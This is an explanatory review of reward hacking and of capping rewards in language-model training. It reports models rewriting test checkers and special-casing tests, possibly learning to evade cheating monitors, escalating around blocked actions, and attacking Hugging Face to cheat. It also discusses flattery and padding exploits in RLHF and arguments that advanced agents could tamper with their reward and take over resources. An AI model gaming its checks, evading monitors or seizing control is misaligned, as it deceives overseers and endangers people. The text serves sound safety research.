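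If no honest solution exists, any cheat with some chance of success has a higher expected reward than honest work. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. Helff and colleagues found a similar pattern in logic puzzles with 20 difficulty levels, where the models they tested took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They suggest that models resort to shortcuts when finding the real rule becomes too difficult. Nearly three quarters of the shortcuts came from one small model, GPT-5 nano, so the totals are weaker evidence about the other models.

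Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on their SWE-bench tasks, where models cheated more when the original version of the task was easy. The two results are compatible because a model can never pass an impossible test honestly, however easy the original task was. The original task's difficulty therefore mainly affects how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut.

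The models in *Steering RL Training* often replaced the checker even when their answer was correct, which protected them against mistakes they had not noticed. In some runs, correct answers became rarer late in training as the models came to rely on cheating alone. Khalifa and colleagues also saw some models abandon correct solutions and cheat instead.

### When the check is sound

If only real solutions can pass, the same pass/fail reward gives a model no reason to cheat. Helff and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with different checkers. The model saw descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to find a rule that separated them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The first checker only tested whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name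 would pass. The second checker renamed all the trains and cars before testing the answer, so a list of names would fail but a real rule would still pass.

Each copy trained for about 500 steps with a maximum reward of 10. Around step 250, the copy trained with the first checker began to receive more reward than the second checker would have given it, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the second checker, the gap stayed close to zero. Since the range of rewards was the same, the difference came from the checker. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model size, but it isolates the effect of the checker's quality better than comparisons between released models can.

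Training with a flawed check does not always make cheating grow. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on simple Python tasks with either the usual three or so tests per task or a different set of about 100. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five runs of 400 steps with each set. The usual tests accepted many wrong programs, which inflated the measured reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the share of wrong programs among those accepted did not grow during training. On new tasks, models trained with the larger set did only 0.2 points better.

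Zhang concludes that training was probably rewarding mistakes the models already made, not teaching them to exploit the tests. The kind of loophole may also matter, because a weak test accepts only particular wrong answers to one task, while replacing run_tests() works on every task and so gives a model more to learn. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider disagreement over whether models inherit their hacking from before reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning amplifies it. The results of Khalifa and colleagues fit both views, since a few examples introduced the behaviour and later training made it dominant.

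### Instructions, penalties and better checks

Telling a model not to cheat has had very uneven results. The table shows the effects Zhong and colleagues measured on conflicting tests and METR measured on one RE-Bench task.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
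| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to report a fault and stop | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a fault and stop | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| "Please do not cheat" | o3, RE-Bench | 80% | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | o3, RE-Bench | 80% | 70% |

METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the fall from 80% to 70% means two fewer runs with cheating and could be chance. The strict prompt, which told models to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, and the option to stop both gave models a way to finish without cheating. METR's prompts ruled out cheating without offering an alternative, which may be why they had so little effect. The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models.

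*Steering RL Training* also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and then remove the request, hoping the model will have learned to cheat only when asked. Once the request was removed, some models rarely cheated, while others had learned to cheat almost completely. The prompt that prevented cheating best also harmed coding performance most.

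Penalties worked better in that study. The researchers used a monitor to flag cheating and subtracted 3 points from the reward for each flagged answer, so a detected cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure with correct formatting. With a perfect monitor, cheating fell to about 0%, and the models coded at least as well as those trained without the loophole. Removing flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them left cheating at 0.9%.

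With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the three runs with a penalty still learned to cheat. Once cheating became common in that run, nine cheats in ten earned 0.5 and the tenth earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would lower the average for cheating to −0.1, but would also punish innocent answers more when the monitor wrongly flagged them. At a penalty of about 3.3, cheating would earn the same on average as an honest failure.

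Making the rewards smaller would not have solved this. If the reward for passing and the penalty were both 1.5 instead of 3, cheating would earn 0.65 on average, which is still more than an honest failure would earn. The bound does help by limiting what an undetected cheat can earn, as it did with the cleaning robot's inspections.

A monitor needs to catch most cheating, but it can still be useful with a fair number of false alarms. In the study, only about half of the answers that the language-model judge flagged were cheats, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats, and penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection. The model also got worse at coding, because it lost points for many innocent answers.

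METR warns that penalising detected cheating may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Steering RL Training* found hints of this. In runs where cheating emerged, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was worse at spotting cheating in long answers. There were too few such runs to be sure that the models had learned to evade the monitors.

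METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for exploits before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. Developers can also restrict access to the tests. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing them, though not from writing special cases.

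Rogero reports broad agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce cheating, but says blocking every way to cheat is usually not feasible. A limit on the score does not limit what an agent might do to get it, and agents often escalate when developers block an easier way to cheat. For example, when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had to complete.

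## Capping the scores of learned reward models

A program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether advice is helpful. For tasks like giving advice, developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a pass/fail reward, a reward model's scores have no limit unless a designer adds one.

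### How a reward model gets its scores

Annotators see a prompt x with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for such comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

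σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, a lead of 4.6 means 99% and a lead of 6.9 means 99.9%. Training adjusts the network so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible.

The scores have no natural ceiling because a wider score lead for the preferred answer always makes the annotators' choice slightly more probable, and only an infinite lead would make it certain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also criticises the standard design for producing a single overconfident number with no information about uncertainty.

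A learned reward model's scores have no natural zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 5 may therefore belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, and a cap of 5 would give both answers the maximum reward.

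### Why very high scores tend to be errors

A reward model's score U is the sum of V, the true quality of the answer, and X, the model's error. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is due to error. If the standard deviation of X is twice that of V, the share is 80%. Selecting answers with high scores therefore also selects for errors that raise the score.

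*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it was trained on and still mislead, because optimisation can concentrate on answers it scores far too highly. Training a language model does this far more thoroughly than picking the best of a few answers.

Fu and colleagues give examples from models trained on unmodified scores. One model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, produced a stream of phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, praised the beaches at length and never compared the prices. Wang and colleagues describe less bizarre exploits. Their models learned to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

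### When a KL penalty fails

The usual defence is the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how often very large errors in the reward model occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

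If the scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is provably a policy with an average score above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. This policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose errors in the score exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that one in a billion of the reference policy's answers has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003.

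With a light tail, making errors larger but rarer doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain in average score. If errors above x have probability e^(−x), giving answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases adds about 10 points to the average score, with a divergence of 9.9. Giving answers with errors above a million in one case out of 100,000 also adds about 10 points, with a divergence of 10.

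If true quality is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, the average score can grow without limit while true quality ends up no higher than under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result holds in the usual RLHF setup, where each token is added to the text and the score depends only on the finished answer. It shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence from the reference policy both grow during training, which might allow quality to grow as well. But they expect little gain in quality under the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a fixed target.

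They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously, then weakening the KL penalty eventually raises average quality without limit. The result can fail without independence, which is a demanding condition. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. If those errors are large enough, nearly all of the highest scores go to these middling answers, even though every error distribution is light-tailed.

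To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the language model would almost never have written it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it cannot rule out better exploits.

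Catastrophic Goodhart therefore probably doesn't explain most of the reward hacking seen with these models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward are not independent of answer quality, and that pursuing high errors makes answers worse.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested heavier tails by applying a power transformation to a reward model's scores. Under a KL penalty, a separate evaluation score first rose with the transformed score and then fell. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence, kept the two scores more closely linked. The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't show how common heavy tails are because the transformation deliberately created them.

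A cap on each answer's score removes the heavy upper tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Capping the average score instead makes the problem worse. If the designer squashes the average and then subtracts a KL penalty, a policy with a few enormous scores can bring the squashed average close to its limit while barely diverging from the reference policy. Any further change in behaviour increases the penalty and adds hardly any reward, so the policies that do best under this objective have almost the same true quality as the reference policy.

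Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can itself misrepresent a goal whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as profit from trading shares.

### What a bounded range guarantees

If every score lies between 0 and c, the KL penalty provides a definite guarantee. In the earlier formula for the best policy, π(y) = π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the number Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. Each of these exponentials is at least 1 and at most exp(c/β). Z is therefore at least 1 as well, which gives

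π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(c/β)

No answer can become more than exp(c/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The same limit applies to the total probability of any group of answers, such as all those that flatter the user. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) builds on a closely related result, that the ratio between two policies of this kind is at most exp(2R/β) if rewards are at most R.

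A factor of 22,000 is large enough for an exploit to dominate the policy's answers. The table shows how common an exploit with a score of 1 becomes under the best policy, depending on the other answers' scores.

| Exploit's share under the reference policy | Other answers earn 0 | Other answers earn 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 60% |

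The limit depends only on the ratio of c to β, so halving both leaves it unchanged. Lowering β alone quickly makes the limit too large to be useful. Fu and colleagues compared values of 0.01 and 0.1 for the penalty β, and at 0.01, with c at 1, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The derivation also applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

The guarantee is much stronger against answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Kwa and colleagues' best adversarial string had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so even multiplying that by e¹⁰⁰ would leave the string vanishingly rare. The limit is too loose to help against lists, padding and flattery, which are common in ordinary text. Whether a cap reduces these habits depends on how much reward they still earn below the cap.

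### The log-sigmoid method

Wang and colleagues derived a cap from the question of what a designer wants from RLHF. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the language model to produce answers as if it had kept only the good ones. Given the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the right reward is then the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

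log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This reward approaches 0 as r rises but has no lower limit. Well below the reference, an extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward.

As an example, they compare two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 10 if it uses raw scores, and by 1.01 if it uses the log-sigmoid. People would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

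Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a reward model of 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that the starting model would exceed on 15% of its answers to the prompt. Models trained on the transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The models trained on transformed scores also used fewer lists and told people to see a professional less often. Very high and very low scores both became rarer, because the model gained more from improving its weak answers than its strong ones.

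The transformation can also help when several qualities matter. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to about the same total, because the second answer's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The transformed scores favour the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

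The cap worked only when combined with the reference score. Applying the log-sigmoid to r alone did worse than using raw scores, and subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training with several rewards at once, makes a related criticism of methods that set one reward target for all prompts, because the highest achievable reward differs between prompts and training towards an unreachable target can encourage shortcuts.

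### Ceilings and curves compared

Fu and colleagues compared several ways of bounding scores, mainly with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback-Binarized, a dataset of paired answers, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then trained the fine-tuned model further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often the resulting model's answers beat those of the fine-tuned starting model. The researchers chose settings that kept the reward model's scores rising, which probably made reward hacking more likely than under more cautious settings.

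Without a cap, answers got worse once the average score passed about 6. In runs with a fixed cap, such as min(r, 5.0), lowering the cap raised the win rate and reduced the scores. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

Fu and colleagues recommend the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the starting model's answer. By default, they average it over ten reference answers, although a single reference answer worked about as well. The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rates are adjusted for answer length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

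| Treatment of the score | Win rate against the starting model | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Clipped around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range between the lowest and the highest. The model trained with min-max scaling had a lower win rate after training continued for a second pass, while the model trained with the sigmoid kept a high one.

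These differences mostly reflect how well each method preserved an early improvement. When Fu and colleagues instead picked the best point in each run, the win rate was 70.5% without shaping, 70.6% with clipping, 69.0% with min-max and 72.2% with the log-sigmoid. They acknowledge that the sigmoid does not raise peak performance, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop training could have done about as well without it.

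The shape of the curve matters as well as its limit. Fu and colleagues also tried a bounded function of r − r_ref that rises slowly at first and steeply later. Training with it was slower than with the sigmoid and still led to reward hacking in the late stages, presumably because it gives the most additional reward at high scores, which are the least reliable. Using r − r_ref without a bound also did much worse than the sigmoid.

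The sigmoid weakens the incentive to reach untrustworthy scores, but it does not remove it either. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to a probability of about 0.8 and became unreliable above it. That probability corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference answer. A model whose answers reach that level can still gain up to 0.2 in reward by raising its score further.

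The log-sigmoid did worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, and its win rate fell during training. Its slope is almost the same as the sigmoid's far above the reference score, so its upper limit is unlikely to explain the difference. Its lack of a lower limit might explain it, as might the higher reference score Fu and colleagues used for it. They set that score at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, which leaves a strong incentive to keep raising scores for longer.

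### Why the moving band failed

Fu and colleagues do not explain why clipping failed while a fixed ceiling succeeded, even though both cut off high scores. Judging from the formulas, the likely reason is that the clipping limit can rise with the scores. Their rule keeps each score within one standard deviation of the running mean, which rises as the model's scores rise.

The moving band limits how far one answer's score can differ from recent scores, but not how far scores can climb over training. Suppose the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation stays at 1. The ceiling is then 3, so the model gains by raising its scores from 2 towards 3. Once its average reaches 3, the ceiling is 4. When the average reaches 6, where hacking set in, the ceiling is 7 and the model still gains by scoring higher. With a fixed ceiling of 5, scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 5.

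Fu and colleagues' curves fit this account, since the clipped model's scores reached the level at which the unshaped model began to hack. The band's moving floor may also have contributed by limiting the penalty for terrible answers to one standard deviation.

Min-max scaling complicates this explanation, because its limits also move, yet it did well for one pass. This may be because it divides scores by their full range. Dividing all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 10, so min-max scaling may have worked largely by strengthening the KL penalty. Clipping leaves the scores in their original units, so it doesn't strengthen the penalty in this way. Testing these explanations would require runs that vary the movement of the limits and the scale of the reward separately.

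### Steadier training or less pressure

A bound could improve results by making training more stable or by reducing the incentive to pursue extreme scores. PPO relies on a critic, a second network that predicts the return. Large rewards can destabilise the critic, as they destabilised the value estimates of Atari agents, and the critic's errors then lead to erratic changes in the language model. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

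In reward hacking, the reward model's scores rise while the answers get worse, whereas if training breaks down, the scores fall too. Fu and colleagues saw both problems when they trained Gemma2-2B on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic. The unshaped model's average score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, then collapsed to about 1.7. Its win rate ended at 40%, compared with about 74% for the model trained with the sigmoid. With Gemma2-9B, the unshaped model's win rate fell from around 50% to zero, and the sigmoid again prevented the collapse.

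GRPO has no critic, and it already rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If steadier value estimates were the main benefit of a bound, the sigmoid should matter less under GRPO, and in these experiments it did. Both Gemma models trained stably with or without the sigmoid, with only mild signs of hacking late in training. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without the sigmoid, but ended near 62% with it. Qwen3-4B-Base finished with a slightly higher win rate without the sigmoid, 84% compared with 81%.

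The Llama training had no critic to stabilise, so its result suggests that a bound also reduces pressure on extreme scores. But the comparison may understate this benefit, because GRPO partly reverses the squashing. Suppose four answers beat the reference by 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. The sigmoid turns these leads into 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, so the last point adds less than 0.005. GRPO then divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which gives the four answers advantages of about −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92. The best answer's advantage is still sizeable, compared with 1.34 from raw scores. A hard ceiling of 3 points or lower would have given all four answers the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

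### How far the evidence reaches

The models in these comparisons have at most nine billion parameters, and the main judge was itself an AI model. DeepSeek-V3 may favour some of the same answers as the reward model and so miss the same faults. Its ratings of the worst failures are credible because the model trained on unshaped reward sometimes gave meaningless answers, but differences of a few percentage points deserve less weight. Fu and colleagues also left open whether a limit other than 1 would work better and how quickly the curve should flatten.

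The sigmoid did little for Qwen3-4B-Base under PPO, so the results do not show that every model needs a bound. Fu and colleagues tentatively attribute the small effect to the model's earlier training in reasoning.

Stopping training early is an alternative to capping the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that quality may begin to fall before the proxy reward stops rising, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. Fu and colleagues present the sigmoid as a way of delaying reward hacking, which gives the developer more time to stop.

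Developers can also avoid the scores with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 74%, above the 62% that GRPO achieved with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B-Base, however, DPO reached about 77%, less than GRPO achieved with or without a bound.

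## Why a capped agent may keep working to be certain

A language model trained on a capped score gives its answer and stops, even if the answer might be wrong. But an agent that goes on acting in the world can keep reducing the chance that it has failed, as Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, an agent that gets its full reward for making ten paperclips has no reason to make an eleventh, but it can never be completely sure that it has made ten, because it may have miscounted or its camera may be faulty. It therefore has a reason to count again, build better instruments and guard the paperclips, with no obvious point at which to stop. Armstrong (2011) had already remarked in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent maximising a bounded utility function might "obsessively count" the paperclips it had made.

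The argument follows from the formula for expected utility. If success is worth the cap c and failure is worth nothing, expected utility is

c × P(success)

Because the capped payoff c is constant, an agent can maximise its expected utility only by maximising the probability of success.

### What another check is worth

Suppose reward is capped at 1 and the agent has a 1% chance of having failed. Each check finds 90% of the remaining faults, and the agent repairs whatever it finds.

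| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain from the check | Gain after a cost of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

If each check deducts 0.0005 from the agent's reward, it stops after two. Without a penalty it never stops, because every further check still raises its expected reward. The argument therefore depends on whether acting reduces the agent's reward.

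Even a very small penalty for each check makes the agent stop fairly soon. If the penalty were a million times smaller, the agent would make eight checks instead of two. If the cap were 100 and the penalty stayed at 0.0005, every gain would be a hundred times larger and the agent would make four checks.

This example depends on the agent being able to repair faults. If it could not repair them, a check would only reveal whether it had failed, and its average chance of success would stay at 99%. An agent that wants paperclips checks when the result could change what it does next, because it gains nothing from certainty itself. It guards the paperclips because doing so directly lowers the chance of losing them.

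In practice, repeated checks also do not keep removing nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If the agent's camera sometimes mistakes staples for paperclips, counting a hundred times repeats the same mistake. An agent that receives no penalty for its actions would then move on to more elaborate checks, such as building a second camera or a laboratory, which is how the argument gets from recounting paperclips to consuming large amounts of resources.

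But the same reasoning rules out many drastic plans, because a plan helps the agent only if it lowers the total chance of failure. If that chance is already one in a million, no plan can add more than a millionth of the cap to the agent's expected reward. Seizing a steelworks to protect the paperclips would be a mistake if it created a more than one-in-a-million chance that people would switch the agent off and take the paperclips away.

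### Securing a reward that never exceeds 1

"Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gives the strongest version of the argument. Its agent receives a bounded reward at every step and aims to keep receiving it, so it always has future reward left to secure.

Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The number is always accurate, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want.

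Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

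Once the camera sees a piece of paper with a 1 on it, the agent gets the maximum reward. It can then improve only the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. People might remove the paper, and an asteroid or cosmic rays might damage the camera. According to the article in The Conversation, more energy can always reduce these risks, so the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

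In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that if an agent can raise its probability of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will choose the actions that do so.

Such a small improvement can be worth a lot when the cap applies to each step. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 per day, does not discount, and loses everything if it fails. A million years of reward then adds up to about 365 million. Reducing the chance of losing it by nine in ten million is worth about 330, so the agent would give up almost eleven months of reward to achieve it. If the total were capped at 100 instead, the same improvement would be worth only 0.00009, and the agent would give up no more than that to achieve it.

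Cohen also says that once the agent is extremely confident of receiving the maximum reward forever, unprecedented actions such as taking apart its own computer become less attractive, because something might go wrong.

The agent's efforts are harmful in this example because they protect the wrong thing. If the agent remained convinced that reward came from the box, it might still seek power to make sure things went well. Cohen answers that the results would then be good by definition, because the box measures how good the world is. He adds that if the reward instead reflected how satisfied a particular person was, taking over the world might lower it, since the person might object.

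### Six assumptions and their exceptions

The conclusion Cohen and his co-authors reach depends on six assumptions. In the interview, Cohen discusses these and cases in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Possible exception |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | An agent trained for a narrow task may do well without such reasoning |
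| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | A designer can deliberately build an agent that does not, as Cohen says he has done |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the intended hypothesis | A chess program would find "reward comes from winning" far simpler than a hypothesis about computers on Earth |
| It can test its hypotheses cheaply | A chess program can only move pieces, and a short-sighted agent would lose much of the time it cares about |
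| Its possible actions include a way to gain enough power to control its reward | A physically isolated agent may have no such actions |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Other advanced AI systems might help to defend people |

The most fundamental objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. The interviewer cites Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" and compares training to breeding dogs. A breeder who always picks the dog that performs a trick best will eventually get dogs that are good at the trick, but the dogs don't need to know about the selection. Similarly, natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet most people don't directly aim to leave many.

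Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal while performing them. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must discover what counts as success in each one. It must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to tamper with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and acts only on events that have happened. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could test behaviour in situations that have not yet occurred.

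This reply works best for agents that continue to receive reward while they work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers often deploy AI systems with fixed parameters after training. Such systems do not explicitly optimise an objective during use, although some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did. Cohen expects agents that cannot see their reward after deployment to be of limited use for some tasks, but that does not show that developers will build agents that can see it.

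Designers may have more control over the third assumption. The interviewer suggests covering the box during training and marking the resulting rewards as false. Cohen says the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed a "false reward" button. This hypothesis still fits all the evidence, but it is somewhat more complicated than the version without the button. With enough such complications, the agent might no longer take it seriously. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether this could work.

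Pessimism is one way to make the second assumption fail. Cohen describes an agent that considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. At least one model is likely to predict a bad result for a radically new plan, so the agent tends to avoid such plans.

Cohen doubts that other AI systems could be relied on to stop an advanced agent. The agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for them too if they did not interfere, and they would have no reason to refuse. This offer works only if the other systems also care about their own reward in this way, so the argument is weaker if one of the first four assumptions fails for them. Cohen also expects the balance between two equally capable systems with directly opposed goals to be unstable.

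Cohen does not expect the argument to apply to only moderately advanced agents. An agent that could not take over the world would risk being switched off if it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward over the long run. The good behaviour of such agents is therefore only weak evidence about what more capable ones would do.

### Charging for effort

A penalty for using effort and resources is the most direct reply to the argument, because it makes the paperclip agent stop after a few checks. Cohen objects that a reward-maximising agent lacks people's instinct that wasting energy is bad, and he thinks it is unclear how to build such a penalty into one.

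A designer can subtract measured energy use from the reward, but that measurement is another proxy. If the penalty covers only the electricity that a robot draws from its own charger, the robot can have another machine do the counting. If the robot can tamper with the meter, even a large penalty will not restrain it.

The penalty for checking must also be large enough relative to the reward at stake. A penalty of 0.0005 per check stops an agent whose total reward is capped at 1, but it hardly deters one that could gain 330 by protecting a million years of reward. A penalty high enough to prevent excessive checking may also encourage shortcuts, as it did with the cleaning robot that covered its lens.

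### Deadlines and short horizons

A deadline removes the incentive to guard a result indefinitely. Suppose an inspector counts the paperclips at noon on Friday and the agent's reward depends only on that count. The agent still has a reason to check and guard the paperclips until then, but it gains nothing from protecting them after that or from measures that take years. It also has no reason to clean up, so any machines it built to guard the paperclips may keep running after the deadline unless someone switches them off.

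A short horizon has a similar effect on an agent that receives reward on every step. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would try to take over the world, since it would hardly have time. Experiments also give up a larger share of the reward at stake when the horizon is short, so the fourth assumption may fail.

The designer still needs a way to tell the agent when the hour is over. If a clock does this, the agent may be able to prolong the period that counts by breaking the clock. Cohen says the safe length of the period then depends on how long the agent would need to break the clock, not on how long it would need to take over the world. He is also nervous about the idea of gradually extending an agent's horizon.

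An agent with a short horizon can still use everything it observed in earlier episodes to predict the effects of its actions, even though it chooses those actions only for reward in the current episode. But it will not sacrifice reward in this episode to prepare for a later one, which makes it less suitable for long projects.

Cohen suggests combining a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent can act only by displaying text on a screen. The episode ends before the operator opens the door, or earlier if a monitor detects that information might leak out. The agent could still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved reward, but it would gain nothing from persuading the operator to do something outside, because the episode would already be over. The disadvantage is that the rest of the world benefits only from what the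 operator understands and can pass on.

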